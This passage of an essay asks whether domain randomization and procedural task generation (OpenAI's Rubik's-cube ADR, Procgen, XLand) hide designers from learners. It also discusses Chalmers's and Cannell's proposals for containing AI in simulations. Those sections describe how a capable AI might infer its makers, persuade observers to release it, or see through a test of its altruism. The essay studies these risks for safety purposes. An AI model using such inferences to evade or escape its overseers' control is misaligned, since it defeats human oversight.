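# Domain randomization and procedural task generation as attempts to hide a designer

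## What does it mean to hide a designer from a learner?

Domain randomization is a way of training a machine-learning system in a simulator that randomly sets physical or visual properties for each episode, such as the friction of a floor, the weight of a box or the colour of the light. Procedural generation is a broader and older technique, common in video games, in which a program uses random numbers to produce levels, worlds or tasks. Either technique lets a small team give a learner far more worlds than the team could build by hand, thousands in some projects and billions in others. The people who write these programs still make decisions about what the worlds contain, and a learner that sees only the output may or may not be able to learn something about those decisions or the people who made them.

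### Training in a simulator

The learner is usually a neural network, and engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The network receives an observation, such as a picture of the squares around it, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that the engineers have designed to be high when it does well. One complete run is an episode. After each batch of episodes, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar circumstances. Engineers don't program the rules of its world into the network, so whatever it encodes about them comes from observations and reward. They train it in simulators because real robots are slow and breakable, while a simulator can run thousands of copies at once and a simulated fall damages nothing.

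In a maze game, the learner starts in one corner and earns a reward when it reaches the exit. Each particular maze is an instance, and the values that fix it, such as the positions of the walls and exit, are its instance parameters. The generator is the whole program that makes the mazes, including the rule for placing walls, the range of sizes, and any check that rejects mazes. The generator settings are the choices that determine which mazes can occur and how often. Given a starting number, called a seed, the generator produces one maze, and the same seed will produce the same maze again.

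In this game, the program places the walls at random, then runs a check the programmer added: it searches for a route from start to exit and replaces the maze if there is none. The exit is therefore always reachable, but the learner isn't told this.

Robotics engineers randomize a simulator so that a controller trained in it will work on a real robot. No simulator gets friction exactly right, and a controller tuned to one wrong value may fail on a real floor. Engineers therefore vary the friction from episode to episode, over a range they hope includes the true value. A controller must cope with the whole range to score well, and if the range does include the true value, the real floor is one more variation. In games, randomizing is meant to help a learner generalize. A learner that trains on a single maze can memorize a sequence of turns, score perfectly, and then fail in the next maze.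 A new maze in every episode makes memorizing useless, and testing on mazes held back from training lets engineers measure whether the skill carries over.

Neither reason involves hiding the designer. An engineer who randomizes friction does not care whether the robot could tell that somebody chose the friction, since that would not interfere with the engineer's goals. If these methods do hide the designer, that is a side effect nobody tuned them for.

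### Keeping a system ignorant of its makers

Concealment is a goal, however, in a separate line of thought in AI safety. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out in a 2010 essay on the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. One precaution would be to create such systems inside a virtual world first, where they could act freely without affecting ours and people could study them before deciding whether to give them wider access. In the ideal case, which Chalmers called leakproof, nothing would get out.

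He thought the ideal was either unattainable or pointless. A system that nobody observes is useless, but observing it gives it a way to affect the world, because what observers see influences what they do. A superhuman system that could talk to its observers could very likely persuade them to release it. Even if it could not talk, it might learn enough psychology from human writing to behave in whatever way would get it released.

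The barrier must also keep information from leaking in. The makers can withhold conversation and books, but the world they designed will still support some inferences about them. Chalmers advised minimizing "quirks of design", along with any hint that the world had been designed at all. He did not expect this to be enough, because a very capable system might find hints that its makers had overlooked, and even without any it could make plans based on the mere possibility that it had makers. In a footnote he half-jokingly imagined inhabitants forming an "unintelligent design" movement, which looks for evidence of design in order to find the creators' weaknesses. They would do better to look for shortcuts and mistakes than to start, as the familiar theological argument from design does, from how well the world is made.

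Chalmers kept the ideal as something to approximate with early, less capable systems. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to the essay's commentators, he also distinguished simulations that someone watches from simulations that run unattended. He expects superintelligent simulators to run millions of worlds at once and collect the statistics at the end, and he considers the danger of leakage greatest in the worlds that someone observes. Training by reward mostly resembles the unattended kind, since an algorithm processes the scores and no person looks at most episodes. But this helps only against outward leaks, because a world's design reveals the same things to its inhabitants whether or not anyone is watching.

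This argument is hard to fault as support for the modest claim that some inference from design is always possible. It does not settle how much a given design reveals, or to what sort of learner. The systems Chalmers mostly had in mind are defined as being as far above the smartest humans as humans are above a mouse. A network that plays mazes is far less capable, and experiments would have to show what it could learn from its maze.

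The most detailed proposal for raising an AI in ignorance came twelve years later. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell described a "simbox" (short for simulation sandbox), a virtual world where developers would raise AI agents among other agents to test how intelligent a given design is and whether it is altruistic. In this scheme, the agents' ignorance protects both the test and the outside world. Agents that know they are in a simulation could spoil the results, and Cannell concedes that a moderately superhuman agent that had also absorbed much of the internet could be hard to contain.

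The agents would therefore be born and die in the simulation. Their knowledge would stay at a level before modern technology, and for the riskier agents, little or nothing beyond a score would ever leave the simulation. They would lack the words "computation" and "simulation" and the ideas behind them. Their senses would fit the physics they grew up with, so an agent raised in a cartoon would find our world as hard to accept as we would find one with four dimensions of space. Magic would replace technology, giving the agents a complicated and useful puzzle without giving them computers to think about. Raw talent does not worry Cannell much, because a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE would probably become a farmer, or at best a Plato or a Pythagoras.

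Cannell does worry about religion. An agent that believes its life is a test, with a reward to follow in an afterlife, has a selfish reason to behave well, so the people running the simulation can no longer tell whether it is altruistic. In a simbox, that belief would also be roughly true. Human societies have arrived at it repeatedly, which leads Cannell to remark that our own world, if it is a simbox, looks poorly designed. Cannell offers Greek philosophy and Confucianism as hopeful counterexamples. The proposed remedy is to have writers craft belief systems with no divine judgement, or with judgement only on matters unrelated to altruism.

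People believed in a maker with purposes long before they had any notion of a simulator, so a learner might reach the same belief without detecting any regularity that reveals a designer. Hiding those regularities would not prevent this. The simbox hides its designers through careful writing rather than randomness, which takes more decisions than an ordinary simulator needs.

Cannell is less worried than Chalmers about how much a superintelligence could infer. Cannell grants in a footnote that, with vast computing power, it might reconstruct the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime of observations, but argues that this would require something like a whole civilization's computers, which would be hard to miss, and that a well-designed simulation may not leak enough information anyway. Cannell's example is a superintelligent player of Atari games, who could know of humanity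 only by imagining great numbers of universes, most of them full of aliens. The example may be weaker than it looks, because many Atari games show the score in base ten, let things fall down the screen, and include ladders, and each of these features rules out many possible designers.

### What the critics of the simbox objected

Most of the published criticism concerns how such a world could be rich enough to be informative without revealing its designer. In *Review: LOVE in a simbox* (2022), McCluskey liked the general idea but named this trade-off as the main concern. He argued that a test of alignment (whether the agent's aims fit those of the people around it) needs a realistic society, because a small village would expose many kinds of psychopath but would not show how an agent treats outsiders. Cannell replied under the review that he saw no reason why testing alignment should need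 more realism than testing intelligence, though he agreed that the number and variety of other agents matter.

The size of the simulated world poses a harder problem. McCluskey worries that if the universe looks poor in resources, the agent may be less ambitious there than it would be in ours, which would make the test misleading. If the universe looks vast, the agent may one day try to build a computer the size of a planet and fail, which could lead it to conclude that it is in a simulation. McCluskey guesses that the simulation would shut down at that point because it would lack the computing power to do anything else.

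In response, Cannell proposed in the same exchange to rule out computers by physical law. The simulation would have a dualistic physics, in which minds are separate from matter and no arrangement of matter can compute. In the reply, Chalmers recalls writing in 1990 about creatures whose thinking runs separately from their simulated surroundings. They look inside their heads, find no brain driving their behaviour, and become Cartesian dualists. They would be right about their own world. Cannell's proposal therefore replaces one clue, the planet-sized computer that fails, with a law of nature that exists because somebody wanted to keep computers out. It is unclear whether the inhabitants could recognize why the law exists, since they would have no other physics to compare it with.

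McCluskey asks how much fiction people with a security mindset would have to write to create many rich worlds that are safe to use. The writers all know about computers and AI, and they would have to keep that knowledge out of every village and legend they invent.

McCluskey rejects the suggestion that an AI could tell whether it is in a simulation by checking whether its stock markets look real or whether it can explain its own origin, arguing that people need long experience of real stock markets to recognize a fake one, and that gaps in the story of human origins are not what led people to wonder about simulations. McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could stop an AI from breaking out if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what happens when they trade it off against other goals. Another commenter was less comfortable with any defence that relies on scarce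 computing power, because an AI that programs much better than people might fit much more intelligence into the same hardware.

Both sides relied on argument and analogy and had no experiments to cite. The simbox also differs from how developers now build their leading language models, which learn from the same kind of human writing that Chalmers and Cannell would withhold. Concealment is still an open question mainly for learners trained only in simulators.

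### What there is to find out

The term "quirks of design" needs a more precise definition before anyone can test for such quirks. A designer fingerprint is a regularity in the tasks that exists because of a designer's decision and from which that decision could be inferred. For example, every maze has a reachable exit because the programmer added a check, and someone who studied enough mazes could infer that the check, or something equivalent, was there.

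The programmer's choice of programming language leaves no fingerprint, because the walls don't depend on it. Regularities that nobody decided are not fingerprints either. For example, the shortest route never visits more squares than the maze has open, but this follows from arithmetic. Fingerprints also differ in how easily a designer could do without them. If a bug keeps the exit off the bottom row, the programmer can fix it and lose nothing. Removing the check that the exit can be reached would allow sealed mazes, which give no reward and waste training time. Chalmers's advice to minimize quirks is therefore harder to follow for the check than for the bug.

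Shrinking the maze to a two-by-two grid makes the arithmetic easy. The learner starts at the top left, the exit is at the bottom right, and diagonal moves aren't allowed. The generator puts a wall in each of the other two squares with probability one half, independently, which gives four equally likely layouts. If both squares are blocked, the learner can't reach the exit, so the check discards that layout. The other three then each appear a third of the time.

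There are three different things a learner might find out here.

The most immediate is the instance, meaning which of the three layouts the learner is in. The learner finds this out by looking, and it needs to know this to choose a route, so no one who wants it to play well would hide it.

The generator here means the facts about which layouts occur and how often. A long run of mazes reveals the check for a reachable exit, though no single maze does. Without the check, the chance that *n* mazes in a row all have a reachable exit is (3/4)^*n*, which for twenty mazes is about 0.3 per cent. If an ideal reasoner started out thinking "check" and "no check" equally likely, it would favour the check by about 315 to 1 after twenty solvable mazes. Those odds are generous, because they assume that the reasoner already knows how the walls are drawn and is considering only two possibilities, neither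 of which is true of a real network at the start.

The last is that a designer made these mazes and wanted the exit to be reachable. The odds of 315 to 1 do not bear on this directly. A program that first tunnels from start to exit and then adds side passages would produce solvable mazes without checking them, and water carving a cave leaves an open passage from where it enters to where it leaves, though no one intended it. To infer a purpose from the regularity, a reasoner needs further beliefs about what happens without a designer.

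"Find out" has several meanings, and much of the confusion about concealment comes from switching between them. In the weakest sense, a learner has found something out if an outsider can read it from the learner. Researchers do this with a probe, a small model trained to recover some quantity from a network's internal activations. Suppose an engineer trains some networks on checked mazes and others on unchecked ones. If a probe can tell the two groups apart, the check has affected the networks' activations, but the networks don't necessarily use that information.

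A stronger sense requires the learner's behaviour to depend on the information. Suppose that looking into a square of the four-square maze slightly reduces the reward, and the learner has just found the right-hand square blocked. If mazes are checked, the square below is certain to be open, and the learner can step down without looking. Without the check, that square is open only half the time, so looking may be worth the lost reward. Training on checked mazes will therefore tend to favour networks that don't look. An engineer can test for this by including a sealed maze and watching whether the learner walks into the wall. A learner that does so relies on the guarantee, though it need not have any idea that mazes could have been different.

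In the strongest sense, the one Chalmers's footnote is about, the learner understands the regularity as someone's decision. Human players constantly reason this way. A player stuck in front of a locked door assumes there is a key somewhere, because the people who made the game would not have put the door there otherwise, and the player can apply that reasoning to games they have never seen. A learner that understood the reachable exit in this way could expect other things from the same designer, for instance that an apparent dead end hides a door, or that somebody is keeping score. Walking into a wall would be poor evidence of this understanding. It would be better evidence if the learner met a new game with different rules and expected it to be winnable because it showed signs of the same designer.

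Anyone who claims that randomization "hides the designer" therefore has to say what is hidden and in what sense. Cannell can let the agents learn the physics of their world fully, as long as they never conclude that it is someone's test. The superintelligence that worried Chalmers requires a much stricter standard, because it might later interpret any regularity that is present. Engineers who train a robot controller, by contrast, hope that its activations will encode the friction of the floor.

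According to one of two rival views, varying an environment removes the traces of its designer. A hand-built world is full of its builder's habits. For example, the exit might always lie to the east and the corridors might always be three squares wide. If a generator picks the direction and width at random, the learner no longer finds anything constant in them to attribute to a designer. On this view, the more properties the generator varies, the fewer habits remain.

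According to the other answer, variety only moves the signs of the designer into the generator's settings. Someone has to choose the range of widths, the rule for placing walls and the check that the exit can be reached, and those choices shape every maze. The direction of the exit is no longer a clue, but the exit can still be reached in every maze, and a billion mazes are far better evidence of that pattern than one.

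## What do designers still decide when the worlds are random?

The two views disagree about what stays constant when a generator varies the worlds, and examining real generators can partly settle the disagreement. Three projects from 2019 to 2023 published unusually full lists of their settings: OpenAI's simulator for a robot hand, OpenAI's set of sixteen arcade-style games, and DeepMind's XLand, a three-dimensional playground that exists in two versions.

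### Ranges set by hand

In the simplest kind of domain randomization, the ranges never change. Engineers might let friction vary between half and twice its measured value throughout training. This approach can greatly reduce a neural network's errors in the real world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network on simulated camera images to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without randomization, its estimates were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and about 129 degrees on real ones. When the simulator varied lighting, colours, camera position and other properties, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

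Somebody has to find ranges that work, though, and at OpenAI this took months of going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. The ranges suited one particular machine. An earlier controller, which turned a plain block in the robot hand, had averaged 18.8 successes in a row. When Akkaya and colleagues tried it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings, it averaged 4.0, and a new controller trained with the old ranges averaged 2.7. They suggest that the new controller failed because nobody had retuned the ranges to the new hardware, which is plausible, although each average covers only ten attempts. If ranges stop working when the robot changes, they must contain some information about the robot.

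### Ranges that widen by rule

The team used automatic domain randomization (ADR) to avoid this tuning. ADR widens a range when the controller performs well and narrows it when the controller performs poorly.

The instance parameters, *d* numbers λ_1 to λ_d, fix one instance of the simulator. The simulator draws each one independently and uniformly between its own lower bound φ_L and upper bound φ_H. These bounds are generator settings, and ADR changes them during training.

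Training begins with no variety because both bounds of every parameter start at the same value, which the engineers calibrated on the real robot. The controller's first world is therefore as close a copy of the laboratory as they could make.

After that, about half of the episodes are ordinary training, in which the simulator draws every parameter from its current range. In the other half, the program tests the edge of one range, which Akkaya and colleagues call boundary sampling. It picks a parameter and one of its two bounds at random, sets the parameter to that bound and draws the others as usual. It then records how many goals the controller achieves, up to a maximum of 50. Once a bound has 240 such results, the program averages them and clears the record. If the average is at least 20 (the upper threshold, t_H), the bound moves outwards by a step Δ of 0.02. If the average is 10 or less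 (the lower threshold, t_L), the bound moves inwards by the same step. Otherwise, it stays where it is. The published pseudocode adds Δ to whichever bound passes the test, but a lower bound has to move down to widen the range.

Suppose that λ for sliding friction can range from −0.10 to 0.14, and that the program has just collected its 240th result at the upper bound. The simulator multiplies the default friction by e^λ, so 0.14 means friction 15 per cent above the default. If the controller averaged 21.5 goals, the upper bound rises to 0.16, allowing friction up to 17 per cent above the default. If it averaged 14, the bound stays the same, and if it averaged 9, the bound drops to 0.12. The lower bound moves separately, based on its own results, so the range can become lopsided when high friction is easier to handle than low friction.

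To measure how far the ranges have grown, Akkaya and colleagues use an entropy, which here is the average logarithm of the ranges' widths:

H = (1/*d*) Σ log(φ_H,i − φ_L,i)

The sum runs over all *d* parameters. In the example, the width of the friction range grows from 0.24 to 0.26. If the only other parameter has a range of width 0.5, the entropy rises from −1.06 to −1.02. At the start of training, every width is zero and the entropy is minus infinity.

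The best Rubik's cube controller, trained with automatic domain randomization (ADR), reached an entropy of 0.479, while the hand-set ranges reached at most −0.569. This means a typical range was about 1.6 wide under ADR and less than 0.6 wide when people set it. On the real robot, the best controller averaged 26.8 goals and completed a full scramble of 43 goals in two of ten attempts. The controller trained on hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 goals and completed no full scrambles. Much of this gap comes from the amount of training, because the best controller trained for months. An ADR controller trained for two weeks, as long as the hand-set version, averaged 3.8 goals.

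ADR therefore automated one of the engineers' decisions, where each range should end, but they still influenced it by choosing the thresholds and how a value of λ translates into physical units. Although the rule treats all parameters alike, the engineers had already decided how much a step would change each one. The simulator multiplies the cube's default size by e^(0.15λ), so one step of 0.02 changes the largest or smallest possible cube by 0.3 per cent. The same step changes sliding friction by 2 per cent and the friction of a spinning cube by 4 per cent.

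They also decided which quantities could vary. Their long list includes the mass of the cube, the stiffness of the hand's tendons, delays between a command and the movement, slack in the motors, and noise in the measurements. It does not include the number of fingers or the number of faces on the cube. Akkaya and colleagues point out that ADR cannot randomize an effect that nobody has modelled. As a partial remedy, they added a second neural network, with new random weights in every episode, that interferes with the hand's movements and pushes the cube, though they still chose where it could interfere. The random network helped more than an opponent trained to be disruptive, perhaps because random networks are more varied.

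The reward is not randomized. The controller gains 5 points for each goal, loses 20 for dropping the cube, and earns a little for getting closer to the goal. One drop cancels four goals, and this ratio stayed the same throughout the roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience used to train the final controllers.

The goals vary, but only within a rule. If the cube's faces are aligned, half of the time the program sets the goal of a quarter-turn of the top face in a random direction. In all other cases, the goal is to straighten any crooked faces and turn the whole cube so that a randomly chosen side points up. The program never sets a turn of a side face as a goal, because the engineers had found top-face turns much easier and any solution can be broken down into turning the cube over and rotating whichever face is on top. Someone who saw only the goals could notice this omission and guess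 that it was made for convenience.

### What the range of gravity gives away

A randomized quantity can still show its designers' influence. By the end of ADR training, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Akkaya and colleagues list its average as 9.80, the value on Earth. (Uniform draws from 6 to 14 would average 10, so 9.80 is probably the default and not a calculated mean.) Gravity in a single episode might be 7 or 13, and nothing about that episode would point to Earth, but the distribution still surrounds Earth's value.

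The default strength and direction of gravity in the simulator are easy to recover. In each episode, the simulator adds a push in a random direction to this default gravity. All directions are equally likely, so over many episodes the pushes cancel out and the average approaches the default. If the push has a strength of 4, an ideal reasoner who measured gravity exactly in each of 10,000 episodes would know the default to within about 0.02.

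Inferring something about the designers from the generator's gravity range takes further assumptions. The range from 6 to 14 m/s² excludes the surface gravity of the Moon, Mars and Jupiter, but includes that of Venus and Saturn. Only the centre of the range suggests Earth, and only to a reasoner who assumes that engineers build their ranges around the conditions at home. A reasoner without that assumption, or without a list of planets, would learn only that things in this world usually fall at a certain rate. Akkaya and colleagues probed the trained controller's memory for the gravity in the current episode, not for the centre of the range.

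An informed observer could also work out from the range of cube sizes which toy was on the laboratory bench. At the end of training, the cube's size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Because the simulator varies size by multiplying, the natural midpoint is the square root of 4.9 × 6.6, which is 5.7. The engineers' starting model has three small cubes to a side, each 1.9 centimetres across, which also makes 5.7.

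The engineers could make these signs of design harder to detect. Gravity might range from 2 to 30, which would put the centre at 16 and leave Earth in an unremarkable position. The controller would then spend much of its training on worlds it will never encounter, and some of them might be too difficult for it to learn anything. But the engineers can't leave Earth's gravity out of the range, because the robot will work there. The method needs this regularity, just as it needs the check that the maze has a reachable exit.

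### Sixteen games and their seeds

In games, designers mostly randomize the layout and keep the physics fixed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, sixteen simple games that each have their own generator. The seed determines a level's layout, its background, and when and where enemies appear. In Chaser, modelled on Ms. Pac-Man, even the enemies' apparently random decisions depend on the seed.

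A generator usually places an object by picking uniformly at random among the valid locations. It builds mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall if the cells on either side are not yet connected. This leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so the mouse can always reach the cheese and the generator doesn't need to check that the maze is solvable. Some other games use cellular automata, which typically start from a randomly filled grid and repeatedly update each square according to its neighbours until caves form. For instance, a square might turn into rock if most of the squares around it are rock.

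The designers still shape the worlds, largely by defining what counts as a valid level. In Miner, where boulders can fall and crush the player, no object may start next to the player. In Jumper, no two obstacles may touch, and the generator roughens long smooth walls because the player needs ledges to climb them. The last platform in Climber always has a star on it. In FruitBot, half of the objects are fruit on average, and in Leaper, a level with more lanes of traffic also tends to have more lanes of river. A learner that plays enough levels sees enough to learn these regularities, and using them would improve its score in some cases.

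In CoinRun, the platforms and obstacles vary between levels, but the player always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. As long as this holds, a network that looks for the coin has no advantage over one that just heads right and avoids obstacles.

All sixteen games share a set of 15 actions and show the learner a 64-by-64-pixel image. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 per cent of the levels in each game are solvable. They also adjusted the difficulty so that standard learning methods would make good progress in 200 million time steps, or about a day on one graphics processor. The mix of easy and hard levels therefore depends on what a common algorithm could learn in 2020 at a price researchers could afford. A learner could hardly work this out from the levels, because it would need to know about computers and algorithms outside its game.

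Designers can also choose the seed. In eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues hand-picked a seed whose level is exceptionally hard to explore, so that researchers could use it as a test. The game's generator produces these levels in the same way as any others.

Still, enough variety does keep networks from relying on particular layouts, as designers intend. Networks trained on a few hundred levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels before the difference disappeared. In another experiment, networks trained on the same levels in the same order every time became competent at the first several, but did badly when the order was random. Variety therefore removes some of the designer's traces, but networks can rely on the rules that all the levels share as much as before.

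### XLand: a program that also writes the games

People wrote the rules of Procgen's sixteen games, but in XLand a program generates the rules as well as the worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a world, a game, and any other players.

The program assembles each world from a stock of tiles, such as ramps and floor pieces at six heights. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse picks a square on a grid, chooses a tile for it, rules out neighbouring tiles that would not connect, and repeats until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area. The program also randomizes the lighting, the proportions of the tiles, and the size, shape, colour and position of the objects. Connected worlds would be rare without the rules for placing tiles. When Stooke and colleagues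 assigned heights at random to a grid of five by five squares, a player could get from every square to every other in only about 0.07 per cent of cases.

Each player in a game has a goal written in a small formal language with four relations: near, on, see and hold. These relations, applied to the two players, nine objects and five colours of floor, yield 212 elementary statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal can join up to three of these statements with "and", and can include up to three such combinations as alternatives. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A player receives a reward of 1 at every time step when its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

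Stooke and colleagues list what they wanted to keep the same in every task: the controls, the form of the observations, how players and gadgets work, the objects' similar physical properties, and the limited stock of tiles. Less conspicuous constants include the definition of "near" as within one metre and the players' height of 1.65 metres, about that of an adult human. To a human observer, that height is an obvious clue that people designed the world, but a learner has no outside measure of length and could at best compare it with other lengths and speeds in XLand.

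The designers also chose how often a learner meets a direct rival, because chance alone gave unsatisfactory results. When the program put goals together at random, it almost never generated a fully competitive game, meaning one in which the two players can never be rewarded at the same moment. The designers therefore set targets for competitiveness and for balance, a measure of how evenly matched the goals are. The program now starts with a random game, tries small edits such as negating a condition or copying an alternative from the other player's goal, and keeps the edits that bring the game closer to the targets.

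Finally, the program filters the proposed tasks. It runs each one ten times with the current learner and ten times with a player that acts at random. It discards a task if the learner already does well, if the learner does no better than the random player, or if the random player does well enough. The thresholds change during training, but the designers chose the three tests.

DeepMind's second version, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), makes the worlds less predictable by adding production rules, which transform objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The program can hide all or part of a rule from the player, who then has to find it by experiment.

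For this version the program generates tasks in advance, and the main single-player pool holds 25 billion. It builds each task backwards, starting with a goal and adding a chain of one to four rules that, triggered in the right order, will produce the objects the goal requires. It then places the first rule's objects in the world, along with up to ten distractors that play no part in the solution. Finally, it adds dead-end rules, which may use up something the player needs and make the goal unreachable. These are meant to discourage learners from triggering every rule they find.

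This procedure makes every chain of rules begin with the right objects in place and lead to the goal in at most four transformations. A learner can come to rely on this and search for the missing step when nothing seems to work, even though the rules are new to it. The learner would have no such guarantee if nobody had arranged the rules around a goal.

A filter then selects tasks from the pool. One version resembles the filter in the original XLand, except that it compares the learner with a player that does nothing. Another keeps an archive of the tasks on which the learner seems to have the most room to improve.

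### Why a count of tasks says little about the decisions

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10^16 layouts, and that the goal language allows more than 10^37 two-player games. The Adaptive Agents Team give a lower bound of 10^40 tasks for XLand 2.0. Task spaces this large may make the designers' decisions hard to see.

A large number of possible worlds mainly shows how choices multiply. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 settings, but its designer picked only two numbers, the number of wheels and the number of digits on each. Adding a fifth wheel would raise the total to 100,000.

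The count of XLand games works the same way. With about 200 elementary statements, there are 1,313,400 ways to choose three. A game for two players, each with three alternatives, needs six such choices, and 1,313,400 to the sixth power is about 5 × 10^36, slightly below the reported figure. By changing a 3 to a 4, the programmer could allow four statements in each alternative and get 14 billion times as many games. The 10^40 tasks of XLand 2.0 also come from a few small numbers: four shapes, three colours, seven predicates, up to five rules with up to three new objects each, seven options for hiding information, and up to twenty objects in a scene.

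Adding a decision can also reduce the count. In the four-square maze, checking for a reachable exit cut the possible layouts from four to three. XLand's connection rules and filters shrink its task space too, and each makes the remaining tasks more alike in some respect. A count also doesn't show how often each task appears. Fully competitive games were possible in XLand before the designers set their targets, so the count would always have included them, but a learner would hardly ever have met one.

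The number of tasks matters for memorization, as the Procgen experiments showed, but it is a poor measure even of variety. The Adaptive Agents Team compared two pools that both used 50,000 games. One combined the games with 4,000 different worlds, for 200 million tasks, and the other with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects in a single empty room, for 250 million. With the single room, performance began to fall once the main part of the network exceeded 42 million parameters (adjustable weights). With the 4,000 worlds, it kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in the comparison. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks took different tests and initially learned from different teacher networks. But the comparison does show that a designer can easily add 50 million tasks while removing most of the variety from the worlds.

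The table lists what varies and what stays fixed in each system.

| System | Random from one instance to the next | Fixed by the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization with fixed ranges | Values within each range | Which quantities vary; both ends of every range; rewards and goals |
| ADR with the Rubik's cube | Size, mass, friction, gravity, delays and noise; random interference; the particular goals | Starting values; thresholds and step size; conversion into physical units; the hand and the type of cube; 5 points per goal and −20 per drop; the rule for choosing goals |
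| Procgen | Layouts, backgrounds, positions and timing | The rules and rewards of sixteen games; which locations are valid; 15 actions; overall difficulty |
| XLand 1.0 | Arrangement of tiles, lighting, objects, goals, other players | The stock of tiles; four relations; bodies and controls; reward of 1 or 0; targets for competitiveness and balance; the filter's three tests |
| XLand 2.0 | Worlds and goals; production rules; which information the player can see | The vocabulary of shapes, colours and relations; the form of a rule; construction backwards from the goal; chains of one to four rules; the type of filter |

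## What does a learner trained on many tasks learn about their source?

A learner can pick up whatever the designers fixed, because it stays the same in every episode, but training may not give it a reason to do so. The best-developed theory concerns meta-learning, in which a learner trains on many tasks and so acquires a procedure for learning new ones quickly. According to this theory, the learner should behave as if it knew how often its generator produces each task.

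### Why many tasks produce a prior

Suppose a network in the four-square maze has to predict the squares instead of walking through them. It gives a probability that the right-hand square is open, observes that square, and then does the same for the square below. The training algorithm penalizes each prediction by its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals an event's true frequency. For an event that happens two times in three, always predicting 2/3 gives an average loss of 0.92 bits, compared with 1 bit for 1/2 and 1.21 bits for 9/10.

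The right-hand square is open in two of the three layouts, so the best first prediction is 2/3. If that square is blocked, the check guarantees that the lower one is open, and the best second prediction is 1. If the right-hand square is open, two equally common layouts remain, and the best second prediction is 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers, but the network only has to remember what it saw and match how often the lower square was open in training mazes that began the same way.

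Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Let θ stand for a task and P(θ) for how often the generator produces it. The predictions with the lowest average log-loss are

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)

The formula sums the predictions from all tasks, weighting each by the task's posterior, its probability given what the learner has seen so far. Before any evidence, the weights are the prior, P(θ).

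Averaging the log-loss over tasks, and then over the sequences each task produces, is the same as averaging it over sequences from the mixture of all tasks. That average is the cross-entropy between the mixture and the learner's predictions, which is lowest when those predictions match the mixture. Dividing the mixture's probability for a sequence by its probability for the sequence's beginning then gives the formula.

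The network learns its prior from the frequencies of the training tasks, which the generator settings determine. A perfectly trained learner would therefore have those settings as its starting assumptions. Not knowing the task in advance adds little loss. Compared with a predictor that knows the task from the outset, the learner's total extra loss over a whole sequence is at most −log P(θ), which is 15 bits for 32,768 equally likely tasks.

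The theorem describes the best possible learner, so it applies to a real network only if the network has enough memory and capacity and training finds the optimum. Ortega and colleagues also assume that the generator can produce the true task. They extend the approach to learners that act, but a learner trained on reward needs to keep only the information that affects its choices. For example, learning a regularity in Procgen's backgrounds does not increase reward if the regularity never changes the best move.

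In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that carry memory from step to step. They chose fourteen kinds of task whose ideal Bayesian solution they could calculate. In ten, the network predicted numbers or symbols, and in the other four it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

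In one prediction task, a source emits three symbols, and the program picks new probabilities for them in each episode, with every combination equally likely. The ideal predictor adds one to each symbol's count, so after a single A it gives A a probability of 2/4. If the program had strongly favoured balanced sources, the ideal predictor might have added ten to each count and given A a probability of 11/31, or about 35 per cent. An observer who knows the rules of the task could therefore tell from a network's second prediction which of these two programs had generated its training data.

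Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task and compared them with the ideal solution over 500 episodes. The networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the ideal. Networks that started with different random weights also converged on the same behaviour.

To compare the internal workings, the team trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the ideal solution's running summary of the evidence, and a third to translate back. The first translation worked well, including for the resulting outputs, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, an ideal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may still distinguish them.

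In a control experiment on the slot-machine tasks, the ideal summary matched the memory of untrained networks nearly as well as that of trained ones, probably because a large random network gives each history its own pattern of activity. Finding information in a network with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

### The list of tasks or the rule behind it

When designers train a learner on a finite set of tasks made by a generator, the prior in this theory could cover only the tasks in that set or every task the generator might have produced. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment in which these two priors lead to different predictions.

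A task in their experiment is a list of eight hidden numbers, **w**. The program picks eight random inputs, **x**, multiplies each by its hidden number, adds up the results, and adds noise with variance 0.25 to get an output, *y*. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, sees up to 16 pairs of **x** and *y* and predicts each *y* from its **x** and the pairs before it. Its weights don't change as it predicts, so it has to work out **w** from the earlier pairs, an ability called in-context learning.

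The program first creates M tasks by drawing each task's hidden numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then uses only those M tasks for training. The inputs and noise are always new. M is the task diversity, and Raventós and colleagues varied it from a handful to about a million.

A learner that expects only the M training tasks should estimate **w** as a weighted average of them:

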